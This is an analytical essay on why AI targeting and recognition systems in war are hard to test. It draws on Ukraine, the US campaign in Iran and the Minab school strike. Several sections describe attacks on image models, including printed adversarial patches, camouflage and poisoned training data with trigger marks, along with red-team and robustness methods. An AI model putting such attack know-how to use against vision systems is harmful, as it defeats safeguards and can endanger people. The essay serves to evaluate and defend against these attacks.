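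Ordinary cameras have similar problems. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It identified the vehicle type correctly 81% of the time in one video, 88% in another and 45% in the third. The average, 71%, does not accurately describe the model's performance on any of the three videos.

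*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) took detectors trained on civilian images and tested them on new footage from military sites in France and Norway. None reached 30% average precision, a score that rewards finding objects, avoiding false alarms and drawing boxes in the right place. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved the results from the air but made them worse from the ground. Some of the low scores reflect harmless errors, such as a box that leaves out a tank's gun barrel. Because all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, the comparison cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of location.

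Training on military images raises scores, but the gain may nearly disappear in bad weather. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, added artificial snow to photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. Training the last layer of a model on such vehicles raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88.0%. But the share of this accuracy that the model kept, averaged over every level of snow from none to total cover, fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying the figures gives an average accuracy of about 30% before training and 32% after it, a gain of less than two percentage points, compared with 32 on clear photographs.

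Tests in familiar conditions can lead a buyer to choose the wrong product. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares detectors of landmines lying on the surface, and their ranking changed in unfamiliar conditions. A buyer should therefore reserve all the images from some places and seasons for the final test, rather than a random selection of images.

Developers can recover some of the loss, especially if they know where the army will fight. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used artificial aerial images to help detectors adapt to new regions. This improved average precision by 4% to 23% over training on the original region alone.

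### What self-driving cars can teach weapon testers

Armed forces publish little about how their AI fails in use, so Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studies autonomous systems, studied self-driving cars instead. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) sorts the cars' 2023 crashes in California into four groups.

| Type of crash | Share |
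|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for something that isn't there, and another vehicle hits it from behind | 50% |
| Poor response to an unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
| Bad plan, although the car sensed its surroundings correctly | 7% |

Cummings writes that developers had anticipated only the last two types, and that the types that accounted for 83% of the crashes emerged after the cars were on real roads. In the best-known case, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet because it had no sensor that could detect her underneath. Cummings concludes that simulation alone will not reveal such failures in weapons. She wants governments to pay for physical test ranges and develop shared test protocols.

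A defender of military AI could reply that these are shares of crashes, not crash rates. Cummings is concerned that 50% of the self-driving cars' crashes were rear-end collisions, compared with about 30% for human drivers. But if human drivers had 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them rear-end collisions, and self-driving cars had 40 over the same distance, 20 of them rear-end collisions, the self-driving cars would have fewer rear-end collisions and fewer other crashes. The cause is also uncertain, as Cummings acknowledges by using the word "possible" in her first group, and developers have changed their software since 2023. Some weapons, such as a gun that defends a ship against missiles on the open sea, also have a simpler job than a taxi in San Francisco because they do not have to deal with cyclists.

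These are good replies to anyone who uses the percentages to show that self-driving cars are dangerous. They are less effective against Cummings's argument about testing, which rests only on the fact that years of development had not prepared the companies for the most common types of crash. The defender's best answer may be that the companies did find those failures by testing cars on the road under human supervision, and could then work on fixing them. Armies can do the same with autonomous lorries, but it is much harder with weapons, which may spend years in service before they are used against a real enemy.

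## What happens to test results when the enemy adapts?

Snow and dust make a recogniser less accurate, but they occur regardless of its weaknesses. An adaptive adversary, an opponent who observes a system and changes behaviour to make it fail, can look for the conditions in which the recogniser does worst and create them.

### Average error and worst-case error

Suppose testers try a recogniser against ten countermeasures, such as different nets and paints. Nine of them make it miss 1% of launchers, and one makes it miss 60%. If the testers use all ten equally often, the average miss rate is

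(9 × 1% + 60%) / 10 = 6.9%.

An enemy who picked countermeasures at random would hide about 69 of every 1,000 launchers, but one who found the best countermeasure and used only that would hide 600.

The recogniser is the same in both cases. Its average error depends on how common each condition is. Climate and geography largely determine this for dust and snow, so evaluators can estimate it. But the enemy decides how often to use each countermeasure, and can use the most effective one every time. If eᵢ is the error under countermeasure i, the recogniser's error is then the worst-case error,

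max(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

This can change which product an army should buy. A rival recogniser that misses 10% of launchers under every countermeasure is worse than the first on average, but much better against an enemy who has found the first one's weakness.

Finding that weakness may not take long. If the enemy tries each of the ten countermeasures on five launchers, 50 in all, and keeps any that hides at least two, it has a 91% chance of keeping the best one and less than a 1% chance of keeping any of the others. But the enemy also has to work out which launchers the recogniser missed, and a launcher that nobody attacked may simply have been out of view. The best countermeasure may also be too slow or expensive for most crews. The real figure could therefore be lower than 60%, or higher if the enemy thinks of a better countermeasure than these ten.

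Testers can at least avoid hiding the 60% in an average. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) advises military evaluators to score subsets of the test data separately, even when nobody knows how common each subset will be. It also advises them to revise the test set when their view of the threat changes.

### Four kinds of interference

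Camouflage hides an object or makes it look like something else. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) collected photographs of seven types of military vehicle under branches, netting and multispectral camouflage. In these close-up pictures, the vehicles were mostly still easy to find but hard to tell apart, because six of the seven types have similar features, such as a turret, a barrel and tracks. A decoy instead causes a false detection, and the attacker may waste a weapon on it.

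Jamming drowns a signal in noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Lima, a Ukrainian system that protects cities from Russian glide bombs, uses both. It can stop a bomb from receiving satellite signals or give it a false position (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine learned how to jam Russian bombs*, 2025).

An adversarial patch is a pattern calculated to make an image model give a wrong answer. For example, the model may fail to detect a car with a patch on its roof, even though a person would see a car with an odd sticker.

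An enemy can also corrupt the training data, for example with false labels. The model may then do well on ordinary test images and fail only when a particular mark appears, so a good test score does not rule out corrupted data. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Ukrainian companies can train drone models on images from social media, where Russians can post pictures too.

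### Experiments with printed patterns

Many attacks on image models exist only as edited image files. To work in a war, the altered pattern must still fool the model after it is printed and filmed in sunlight, from a distance, by a moving camera.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares the two settings for a detector of cars seen from above. The patches lay either on a car's roof or on the ground around it. Cameras filmed three real cars from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. The paper's table of physical results cites an earlier study, so these trials may not be new. The table below shows roughly how much of the detector's confidence remained in the street scene.

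| Position of the patch | Added to images by computer | Printed and filmed |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 27% | 20% to 34% |
| Around the car | 14% | 43% to 75% |

The patch around the car worked better than the roof patch on a computer but worse outdoors. Even the roof patch was unreliable. In one sunlit trial in a car park, the detector kept 75% of its confidence despite the patch.

In the digital tests, the detector's average precision fell from 56% to 20% with a random pattern on the car's roof, and to 6% with the calculated one. A random pattern was therefore enough to cause most of the loss, although Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the calculated patterns.

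Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, controlled for this by comparing each patch with an ordinary decal of the same size. They also measured which colours their printer could produce and restricted the patch to those. In simulated views from almost directly above, the patch fooled one model in 69% of cases at 19 to 30 metres but in only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It had little effect on the four object detectors, whose failure rates were at most 2.6 percentage points higher than with the ordinary decal.

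The researchers then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances that reproduced the view from a drone. They took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same view with and without the decal. In the 21 pairs that fell within the simulated range of altitudes, the decal never fooled the detector. By the zero-failure formula, the decal's success rate is at most 13.3% at 95% confidence, so the test does not rule out the 12.1% found in simulation. That limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven poses. If photographs of the same pose always gave the same result, there would be seven independent trials, and the limit would be about 35%.

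*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports the opposite result from a different experiment with scale models. The researchers projected images onto 3D-printed scenes with vehicles 18 centimetres long and photographed them with a phone. The detector missed every camouflaged vehicle, but the sample was too small to report average precision.

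An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. *SAIPAS* (2025) describes a simulated attack that fooled radar recognisers 37.0% of the time when its designers had sample images only at viewing angles 90° apart, and 99.2% of the time when they knew the angles exactly. Vehicle crews seldom know the angle from which a radar will observe them.

These results show that testers can't assume a patch will fail outdoors because it is hard to print, or that it will work there because it worked on a computer. The results don't give an army a failure rate to plan with, because none of the experiments tested a recogniser in military service and most used simulations or models.

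### Excalibur and JDAM in Ukraine

The best public figures on how an adapting enemy can reduce a weapon's accuracy are for Excalibur, an American artillery shell. It steers towards programmed coordinates using GPS and an inertial unit, which tracks the shell's motion. It is not an AI system and does not have to be trained to recognise targets.

The US Army tested one version, the Increment 1b, in Arizona in early 2014. According to DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, the shell had an estimated reliability of 97%, against a requirement of 90%. Half of the shells landed within 2 metres of the aim point, and the requirement was 10 metres. The shell met that accuracy requirement with and without GPS jamming.

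Ukraine assessed nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells its forces fired between December 2022 and August 2023. The Kyiv Post, citing American newspapers, reports that the hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August. The cost of each successful strike rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. Ukraine attributed this to Russian jamming.

The 6% is uncertain. The Washington Post reported that Ukrainian crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and that observers did not see where many of them landed. Some crews may have programmed the shells badly, and published accounts do not specify which version they fired. The Aviationist's *Ukrainian JDAM-ERs Will Be Equipped With Home-On GPS Jam Seekers* (2024) puts the starting figure at 70% instead of 55%. The loss of accuracy was still probably large, since Ukrainian crews stopped using the shell and Ukrainian officials said Washington stopped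 sending it because it failed so often.

The Arizona result may have been correct for the jamming the testers used. But Russian units could use other equipment, put it elsewhere and change their methods after seeing where shells landed. AI testers face the same problem. Adding camouflage or jamming makes a test more realistic, but the testers' countermeasures stay fixed, while a real enemy keeps improving its own.

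Another American weapon, the JDAM kit that turns an unguided bomb into a GPS-guided one, did recover from jamming for a time. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and within weeks Russian jamming was making bombs miss by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The United States and the manufacturers supplied more resistant kits in May. Russian forces then increased their jamming, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July, although it was above 60% for much of the year. In 2024 the US Air Force ordered seekers that guide the bombs towards jammers, under a contract worth about $23.6 million (The War Zone's *JDAM-ER Winged Bombs With Seekers That Home In On GPS Jammers*).

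Russia has had to upgrade its bombs too. Their satellite antennas went from four elements to eight by March 2024, 12 by April 2025 and later 16. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) describes journalists' attempt to measure the effect from craters in satellite images. In one area in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside open fields, about 1.3 times as many as random bombing would produce. In another area from May to July 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5. It fell slightly over those months, perhaps because Ukrainian jamming had begun to catch up.

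The journalists did not know where the Russians were aiming, and they compared two different parts of the front. Location may affect accuracy more than the antenna does. bne IntelliNews' *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate* cites an analyst who found that precision ranged from as low as 10% in some sectors to 80–90% in others.

### Drones that choose their own targets

AI guidance is partly a response to jamming. A drone that recognises its target with its own camera can keep going after it loses contact with the pilot. CSIS reports that target-recognition systems on Ukrainian drones can lock on to targets up to 2 kilometres away. Ukrainian soldiers have said that one such drone, the Bumblebee, works with or without a pilot, even under jamming (LB.ua, *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо*, 2026). *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch,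 2026) describes Russian drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider reported that a CSIS researcher called the strike the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians. According to Meduza (2026), an operator is thought to send such a drone towards a place, where the drone itself selects a final target such as a propane tank.

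Some of the drones in the attack failed to explode, and Ukrainian experts examined their computers. The data were not encrypted, so the experts could see which kinds of object the software was trained to attack. Encryption would only have slowed them down, because a drone that works without a radio link has to carry its recognition software on board. An enemy that recovers this software can try out countermeasures such as paint patterns on a computer, as often as it likes, before using them on vehicles. Tests based on the assumption that the enemy knows nothing about the software are therefore too optimistic for any drone that may crash intact.

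In 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said that a new weapon in Ukraine was at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures emerged, and that radios needed reprogramming or replacing after about three months. He was speaking of weapons in general, and there seems to be no comparable public figure for AI-guided drones. There also seems to be little public evidence on how often decoys fool them. Countermeasures to target-recognition software could take longer, because an army has to repaint or cover thousands of vehicles instead of retuning a transmitter. They could also come sooner if the enemy has captured the model.

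### What a red team can establish

A red team is a group of friendly testers who play the enemy. The National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023) summarises remarks by Jane Pinelis, then a Pentagon official responsible for AI assurance, at an Air Force workshop in 2022. Her office last tested a model for "resilience", meaning how well it withstands deliberate attacks and recovers from them, which is one place for red teaming. The office was also planning a handbook on AI red teaming. Pinelis accepted that nobody can test for everything.

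A red team needs to hide a real launcher from a recogniser only once to prove that the recogniser has a weakness, but that success does not show how often the enemy will find or use the same method. A success on edited images proves less, since a pattern added to an image may not work once someone prints it.

When a red team finds nothing, the result applies only to that team, with its budget and time. Suppose there are 1,000 possible paint patterns and one of them fools the system. A team that tries 100 at random has a 90% chance of missing it. By the zero-failure formula, the team could then correctly report with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of patterns work. But an enemy who tries all 1,000 will find the one that works and can then use it on every vehicle.

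Shrestha and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. Their first attack on one image model succeeded in only 0.5% of cases, hardly more than the 0.3% for an ordinary decal, because the attack's calculations had gone wrong. After they repaired it, it succeeded in 5.9% of cases. A red team that had stopped after the first attempt would have wrongly concluded that the model was almost immune.

### Stronger attacks and mathematical guarantees

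A red team can learn more by using adaptive attacks, in which the testers know how the defence works and design the attack to get round it. For example, many defences try to detect a patch by its fine, busy texture. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that their smoother patches might be harder for these defences to find, but they did not test this. A defence that has faced only busy patches has therefore not had a severe test. Adaptive attacks give a better estimate of what a skilled enemy could do, but the estimate is still a lower limit because the enemy may be more skilled than the testers.

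Certified robustness promises an upper limit instead. It is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind and size can alter a model's answer. In one method, a computer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half, and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

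can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, then R is about 0.58. The guarantee then covers faint changes across a whole image, but it doesn't cover turning a patch of 10 by 10 pixels from black to white. That is a change of size 10, about 17 times R.

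Other methods defend specifically against patches. One divides an image into overlapping vertical strips, has the model classify each strip separately, and chooses the label given to the most strips. If an image 100 pixels wide is divided into 100 strips, each four pixels wide, a patch ten pixels wide can touch at most 13 of them. If the model would label 60 strips "launcher" and 30 "lorry" without the patch, the patch can at worst switch 13 from "launcher" to "lorry". That leaves 47 against 43, so the result is still "launcher" whatever pattern the enemy prints.

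This is a much stronger result than a red team can give, since it covers patterns that nobody has thought of. But it holds only within limits that the enemy can exceed. When a drone halves its distance to the vehicle, a patch that was ten pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide, and the guarantee for ten pixels no longer applies. Nor does the guarantee cover a net over the whole vehicle. The proof also shows only that the model's answer will not change, so if the model mistakes a clean picture of a launcher for a lorry, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer too. Testers still need representative images to find out how often the guaranteed answers are right.

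### More sensors

A weapon with several kinds of sensor is harder to mislead. Britain's Storm Shadow missile combines GPS with two other navigation systems, one of which matches the terrain below to a stored map. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post that this made it less vulnerable to jamming, although Russian air defences still shot some of the missiles down.

The benefit of using several sensors depends on whether the enemy can defeat them at the same time. Suppose jamming defeats satellite navigation 90% of the time and cloud defeats terrain matching 10% of the time. If the two are independent, both fail 9% of the time. But an enemy who also lays smoke where the jammers are may make terrain matching fail much more often there. Multispectral camouflage is meant to hide a vehicle from more than one kind of sensor.

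GPS problems may not fully explain why guided weapons became less effective in Ukraine. Some guided shells from other Western countries used different guidance and also became less effective, for reasons that remain unclear. Testers therefore need to try countermeasures in combination and measure how often the whole weapon fails.

### Faster updates

If countermeasures are inevitable, an army can try to respond quickly. Small recognisers suit this because developers can retrain them on new images and load them onto cheap chips. Heavier weapons have a mixed record of quick fixes. A senior American official told The Washington Post that fixes for jamming had sometimes taken only hours or days, but gave no examples. A source told Reuters in 2024 that Boeing would need months to fix a ground-launched glide bomb that Russia had jammed (The Star's *Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian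 jamming* (2024)).

A weapon's average hit rate depends on how quickly fixes arrive after the enemy adapts. Suppose a weapon hits 55% of its targets for two weeks, until the enemy finds a countermeasure, and then 6% until a fix arrives. Each fix restores the 55% rate, and the enemy needs another two weeks to defeat it.

| Time to field a fix | Average hit rate |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 49% |
| 9 days | 36% |
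| 60 days | 15% |

The first two rows also show that if developers can produce a fix in two days, an extra week of tests lowers the average hit rate from 49% to 36%. A commander may reasonably prefer the less tested version if a miss means only a wasted drone. The case for waiting is much stronger if the new version might attack friendly vehicles or civilians.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of updates. JDAM's hit rate was at its lowest two months after the improved kits arrived. Developers cannot start on a fix until someone notices that the weapon is missing its targets and works out why, which is difficult when nobody sees where many of the shots land. New training images from the front may include vehicles that the enemy has disguised or staged, and faster retraining leaves less time to check for them.

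## Can combat itself serve as the test?

Developers who update a weapon every few weeks during a war already do much of their testing in combat, and there is a good case for this. Enemy troops hide their vehicles as well as they can, among wrecks, tractors and smoke that no range fully reproduces. A large war also provides far more trials than a range. The zero-failure formula requires about 3,000 trials to exclude a failure rate of one in 1,000, and an army can use that many drones within weeks. When a weapon fails, the crew can tell its developers the same day. CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* argues that anyone who wants credible autonomous weapons must train them in real war conditions.

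Like a red team, combat is good at exposing weaknesses that developers didn't expect. A system's failure rate is harder to learn from combat, because someone has to find out what happened each time troops used the system.

### Ukraine's test programme and data

In July 2025 Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports defence technology, launched a programme called "Test in Ukraine". Allies hand over prototypes of drones, jammers or AI products, and Brave1 returns a detailed report on how they performed on the battlefield, with suggested changes (Euronews, *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*, 2025). A month after the launch, Brave1 had 45 foreign applications (Kohanets, *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms*, 2025). By May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were running tests (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield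 Lab for Next Generation Drone Warfare*). Airbus agreed in July to bring its technology into the programme (Airbus, 2026).

Some of these tests take place away from the fighting. *Western companies line up to test their weapons in Ukraine* (bb.lv, 2026) cites Brave1's chief executive as saying that approved companies can use a testing ground with conditions close to combat. A product "tested in Ukraine" may therefore never have faced a Russian unit. Brave1 also sends its report to the supplier, who has little reason to publish an unfavorable one.

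Ukraine also shares recordings from the war. More than 100 Ukrainian companies had access to its Brave1 Dataroom by June 2026, according to *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine). The collection includes ordinary and thermal images of flying drones, taken by different sensors in different weather and at different times of day. In March 2026, Ukraine opened battlefield data to its allies (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*, 2026). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) puts the archive at more than two million hours of drone footage, growing by over five terabytes a day.

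In August Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian defence ministry platform that holds about five million images and video frames, according to The Record's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). At 25 frames a second, that would fill only about 56 hours of video, although frames from many flights are more varied than those from 56 hours of continuous footage.

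Testers can also use such data to score a recogniser, but the labels omit any launcher hidden so well that no analyst noticed it. Missing that launcher doesn't lower the recogniser's score, and detecting it appears to be a false alarm.

Ukraine's defence ministry says systems trained on its data help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry could calculate that share of all targets only if it knew how many there were, including those nobody saw. A Ukrainian drone developer told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage. The two figures may refer to different systems and sets of targets. The ministry also reports that one developer can automate 95% of the work of intercepting a drone, which is not the same as a 95% success rate.

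### Counting targets in Iran

The US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest documented use of AI in targeting. Articles about it often cite 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Both figures originally counted all the targets that US forces attacked, by any method.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first gave the figure of 1,000 targets in a day when he described a campaign of aircraft carriers, bombers and cyberattacks, *US Reveals Epic Fury* reported. The Washington Post then linked the figure to AI, saying that the military had used Maven to strike that many targets, in an article that appears in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). But the Post's two sources said that Maven, working with Claude, had suggested "hundreds" of targets, according to Oninvest's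 *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*.

Later articles merged the two numbers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) likewise says the military used Claude to "generate and prioritize" about 1,000 targets.

The larger figure comes from a White House count in April, which Klare breaks down into more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets, 1,450 industrial targets and others. In May Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, repeated it in a speech about Maven. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* quotes him as saying "13,000 targets in 38 days", but also calls them 13,000 airstrikes, although one target may take several strikes.

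| Figure | What it counts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck | General Caine |
| "Hundreds" | Targets that Maven suggested in planning | Two sources of The Washington Post |
| Over 11,000 by 28 March | Targets struck | U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) |
| Over 13,000 in 38 days | Targets struck | White House |
| About 20 billion in a day | Tokens, the pieces of text that language models process | Pentagon spokesperson |

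None of these measures accuracy. No public figure seems to exist for the share of Maven's suggestions in Iran that were wrong, the number that analysts rejected, or the number of attacked sites that had been misidentified. Stanley said his office was testing its algorithms diligently, but Breaking Defense reported no error rates, and the Pentagon declined to give the publication specific examples of the system's output. The White House called all 13,000 targets legitimate, but Klare points out that The New York Times and other news organisations reported the destruction of civilian buildings.

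The Pentagon's wider claims about AI have the same weakness. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) found it unclear whether the resulting work was any good.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. In September, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News. The White House rejected the findings.

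The Pentagon's investigation looked at AI's part, but the Pentagon had not published the results by 23 October 2026. Investigators sent their findings in April to US Central Command, which ran the campaign, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the November elections. The public account of AI's part therefore depends on officials and other unnamed sources who spoke to journalists.

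According to these sources, the first failure was that US intelligence analysts, who had noticed by 2019 that the site had changed, recorded this in a system not connected to the main military database. The Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026), relaying American reports, adds that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven Smart System, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

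According to Bloomberg's account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Maven then included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

Other sources put more of the blame on people, a view reported in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three people told CNN that the targeting platform did contain alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If so, Maven's users may have been warned about old records in general but not about this one specifically. The system's logs could show which warnings appeared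 and who dismissed them.

Central Command, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have since made dozens of changes to help Maven flag inconsistencies and distinguish civilian buildings from military ones. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Maven still cannot correct the official databases. Even a perfect score on a test of Maven's object detection would not have ruled out the failure at the school, because image recognition did not cause it.

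### Scoring a strike

The Minab strike could easily count as a success in a combat record. If the UN mission is right about the point of impact, the attack hit the building that US forces had aimed at. It would count as a hit if scored on whether the weapon destroyed its target, or if checked against the military database, which listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Establishing the facts after a strike requires independent evidence, much of which the attack may have destroyed. Death counts differ even for this strike, which has received far more scrutiny than most. The UN mission counted 157 dead, while Iranian state media's figures, according to one report, were 168 children and 14 adults.

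The same software may also help to judge the result of a strike. CSIS explains that a user can order a strike in Maven Smart System and then follow the strike's effects through surveillance feeds. TASS's *US uses AI to identify targets in preparation for operation against Iran* relays a Washington Post report that the AI tools also evaluate strikes. If recognition software mistakes a lorry for a launcher before an attack, it may make the same mistake when it assesses the wreck.

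Correct strikes are often easier to confirm than mistakes. A burning ammunition store explodes repeatedly, but an empty barn just collapses, and the attacker may never learn that it was empty. Suppose a system chooses 1,000 targets and 700 of them are correct. The attacker later confirms 378 (54%) of the 700 correct choices, but discovers only 42 (14%) of the 300 mistakes. The system was then right in 90% of the confirmed cases, but in only 70% of all cases.

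| True result | Targets | Share confirmed | Cases confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 54% | 378 |
| Wrong | 300 | 14% | 42 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 420 |

Among the confirmed cases, 378 of 420 are correct, so the system appears to be right 90% of the time when it is really right 70% of the time. If a is the true accuracy, and r and w are the shares of right and wrong choices that the attacker confirms, the apparent accuracy is

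ar / [ar + (1 − a)w].

This equals a only when r and w are the same. When they differ, a larger war would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to a. With 13,000 targets and the same confirmation rates, the usual 95% margin around the apparent accuracy would run from about 89% to 91%.

Without knowing the confirmation rates, an analyst could say only that at least 378 of the 1,000 choices were correct and at least 42 were wrong, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 37.8% to 95.8%.

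### Cases that leave no record

Strike records also leave out the targets that a system failed to find. An attacker may learn of a missed launcher if it fires, but not if it stays hidden and drives away. At best, the records can therefore show how often the chosen targets were correct, but not what share of all targets the system found.

Losing contact with weapons causes a similar problem. Suppose an army launches 100 drones that can finish an attack by themselves, and jamming cuts the video from 40 of them. If 48 of the other 60 hit their targets, the recorded success rate is 80%. The true rate could be anywhere from 48%, if all 40 unseen drones missed, to 88%, if they all hit. Troops rely on AI guidance most when jamming has cut the link, which is also when they are least likely to receive a recording.

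The organisations with the most data have reasons to report good results. Manufacturers want to call their products combat-proven, Ukraine wants foreign investment and weapons, and governments at war want to appear effective and lawful. Their figures may still be correct, but an evaluator needs the individual cases to check them.

Conditions may also change before anyone has collected enough cases. Suppose a unit launches five drones a day and replaces their software after six weeks, or 210 uses. If none of the drones attacked a friendly vehicle in that time, the zero-failure formula would rule out a rate above about 1.4% per use. A version that made this mistake once in 1,000 uses would have an 81% chance of being replaced before it made one.

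Pooling records from 100 such units would give 21,000 uses, which is an advantage of wartime data. But the units would need to use the same version, keep comparable records, and face similar countermeasures.

### Records that would turn use into evidence

A useful log would store the images and other data as the system received them, the versions of the software and databases, the system's output and confidence, any warnings, and what the operator did. Developers could then replay a failure and test whether an update fixes it. Investigators could tell whether the cause was a recogniser's mistake, an outdated database entry or an ignored alert. Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for investigators to examine how the military may have used AI in intelligence, targeting decisions and precautions, and for the results to be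 made public.

The log has to start before the outcome is known and include every use, not only the strikes that someone later finds interesting. Drones that may not return need to send at least a short record while they still have a link. If they send nothing, the army should count them as unresolved rather than leave them out.

People outside the unit and the supplier should then assess the damage, preferably without first seeing the system's label. They can't investigate everything, but a random sample goes a long way. In the example with 1,000 targets, 580 cases remain unresolved. Suppose assessors pick 100 of these at random, manage to settle them all and find that 56 of the choices were correct. They would estimate the total number of correct choices as

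378 + 0.56 × 580 ≈ 703.

That puts the accuracy at about 70%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The 100 random cases correct the bias in the 420 that were easy to confirm. But if assessors can settle only 60 of the 100, the bias may return, because those 60 may again be the easy ones.

Assessors also need to sample what the system and its operators rejected. If analysts reject a suggested target, the army should record their reason and later check some of these decisions, since the suggestion may have been correct. Assessors need a separate sample of objects that the system never flagged.

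Suppose a recogniser examined 100,000 objects and flagged 1,000, of which 700 were launchers. Assessors use other intelligence to check a random sample of 500 of the 99,000 unflagged objects and find two launchers. This suggests that the recogniser missed about 396 launchers and found 64% of the total. But with only two cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 93%. A sample of 5,000 with 20 launchers would narrow the range to 53% to 74%. Assessors can save some of that work by oversampling objects that the recogniser nearly flagged, as long as they correct for this when they calculate the total.

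## Can a human operator be counted as the safeguard?

Armies often answer doubts about a targeting system's errors by saying that a person makes the final decision. In an assurance case, this is a claim that operators will catch enough of the system's mistakes, and it needs evidence like any other claim.

### Testing the operator and the machine together

Suppose a system's output is right with probability a. Its operator catches and corrects a share c of the wrong outputs, but also overrides a share v of the right ones. Together they make mistakes at a rate of

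(1 − a)(1 − c) + av.

*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system that is 95% reliable may do worse in use than one that is 90% reliable, if people struggle to correct the first. For example, operators might catch 20% of the first system's mistakes and 80% of the second's, and override 1% of each system's correct outputs. The error rate after operators step in would then be about 5% with the first system and 3% with the second.

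A test of the software alone measures only a. Testers need people to estimate c and v, and testing with people is slow. A computer can run a recogniser on thousands of stored images overnight, but Helmer and colleagues expect tests of most systems to have tens of participants at best. There is not yet a validated way to simulate the operators.

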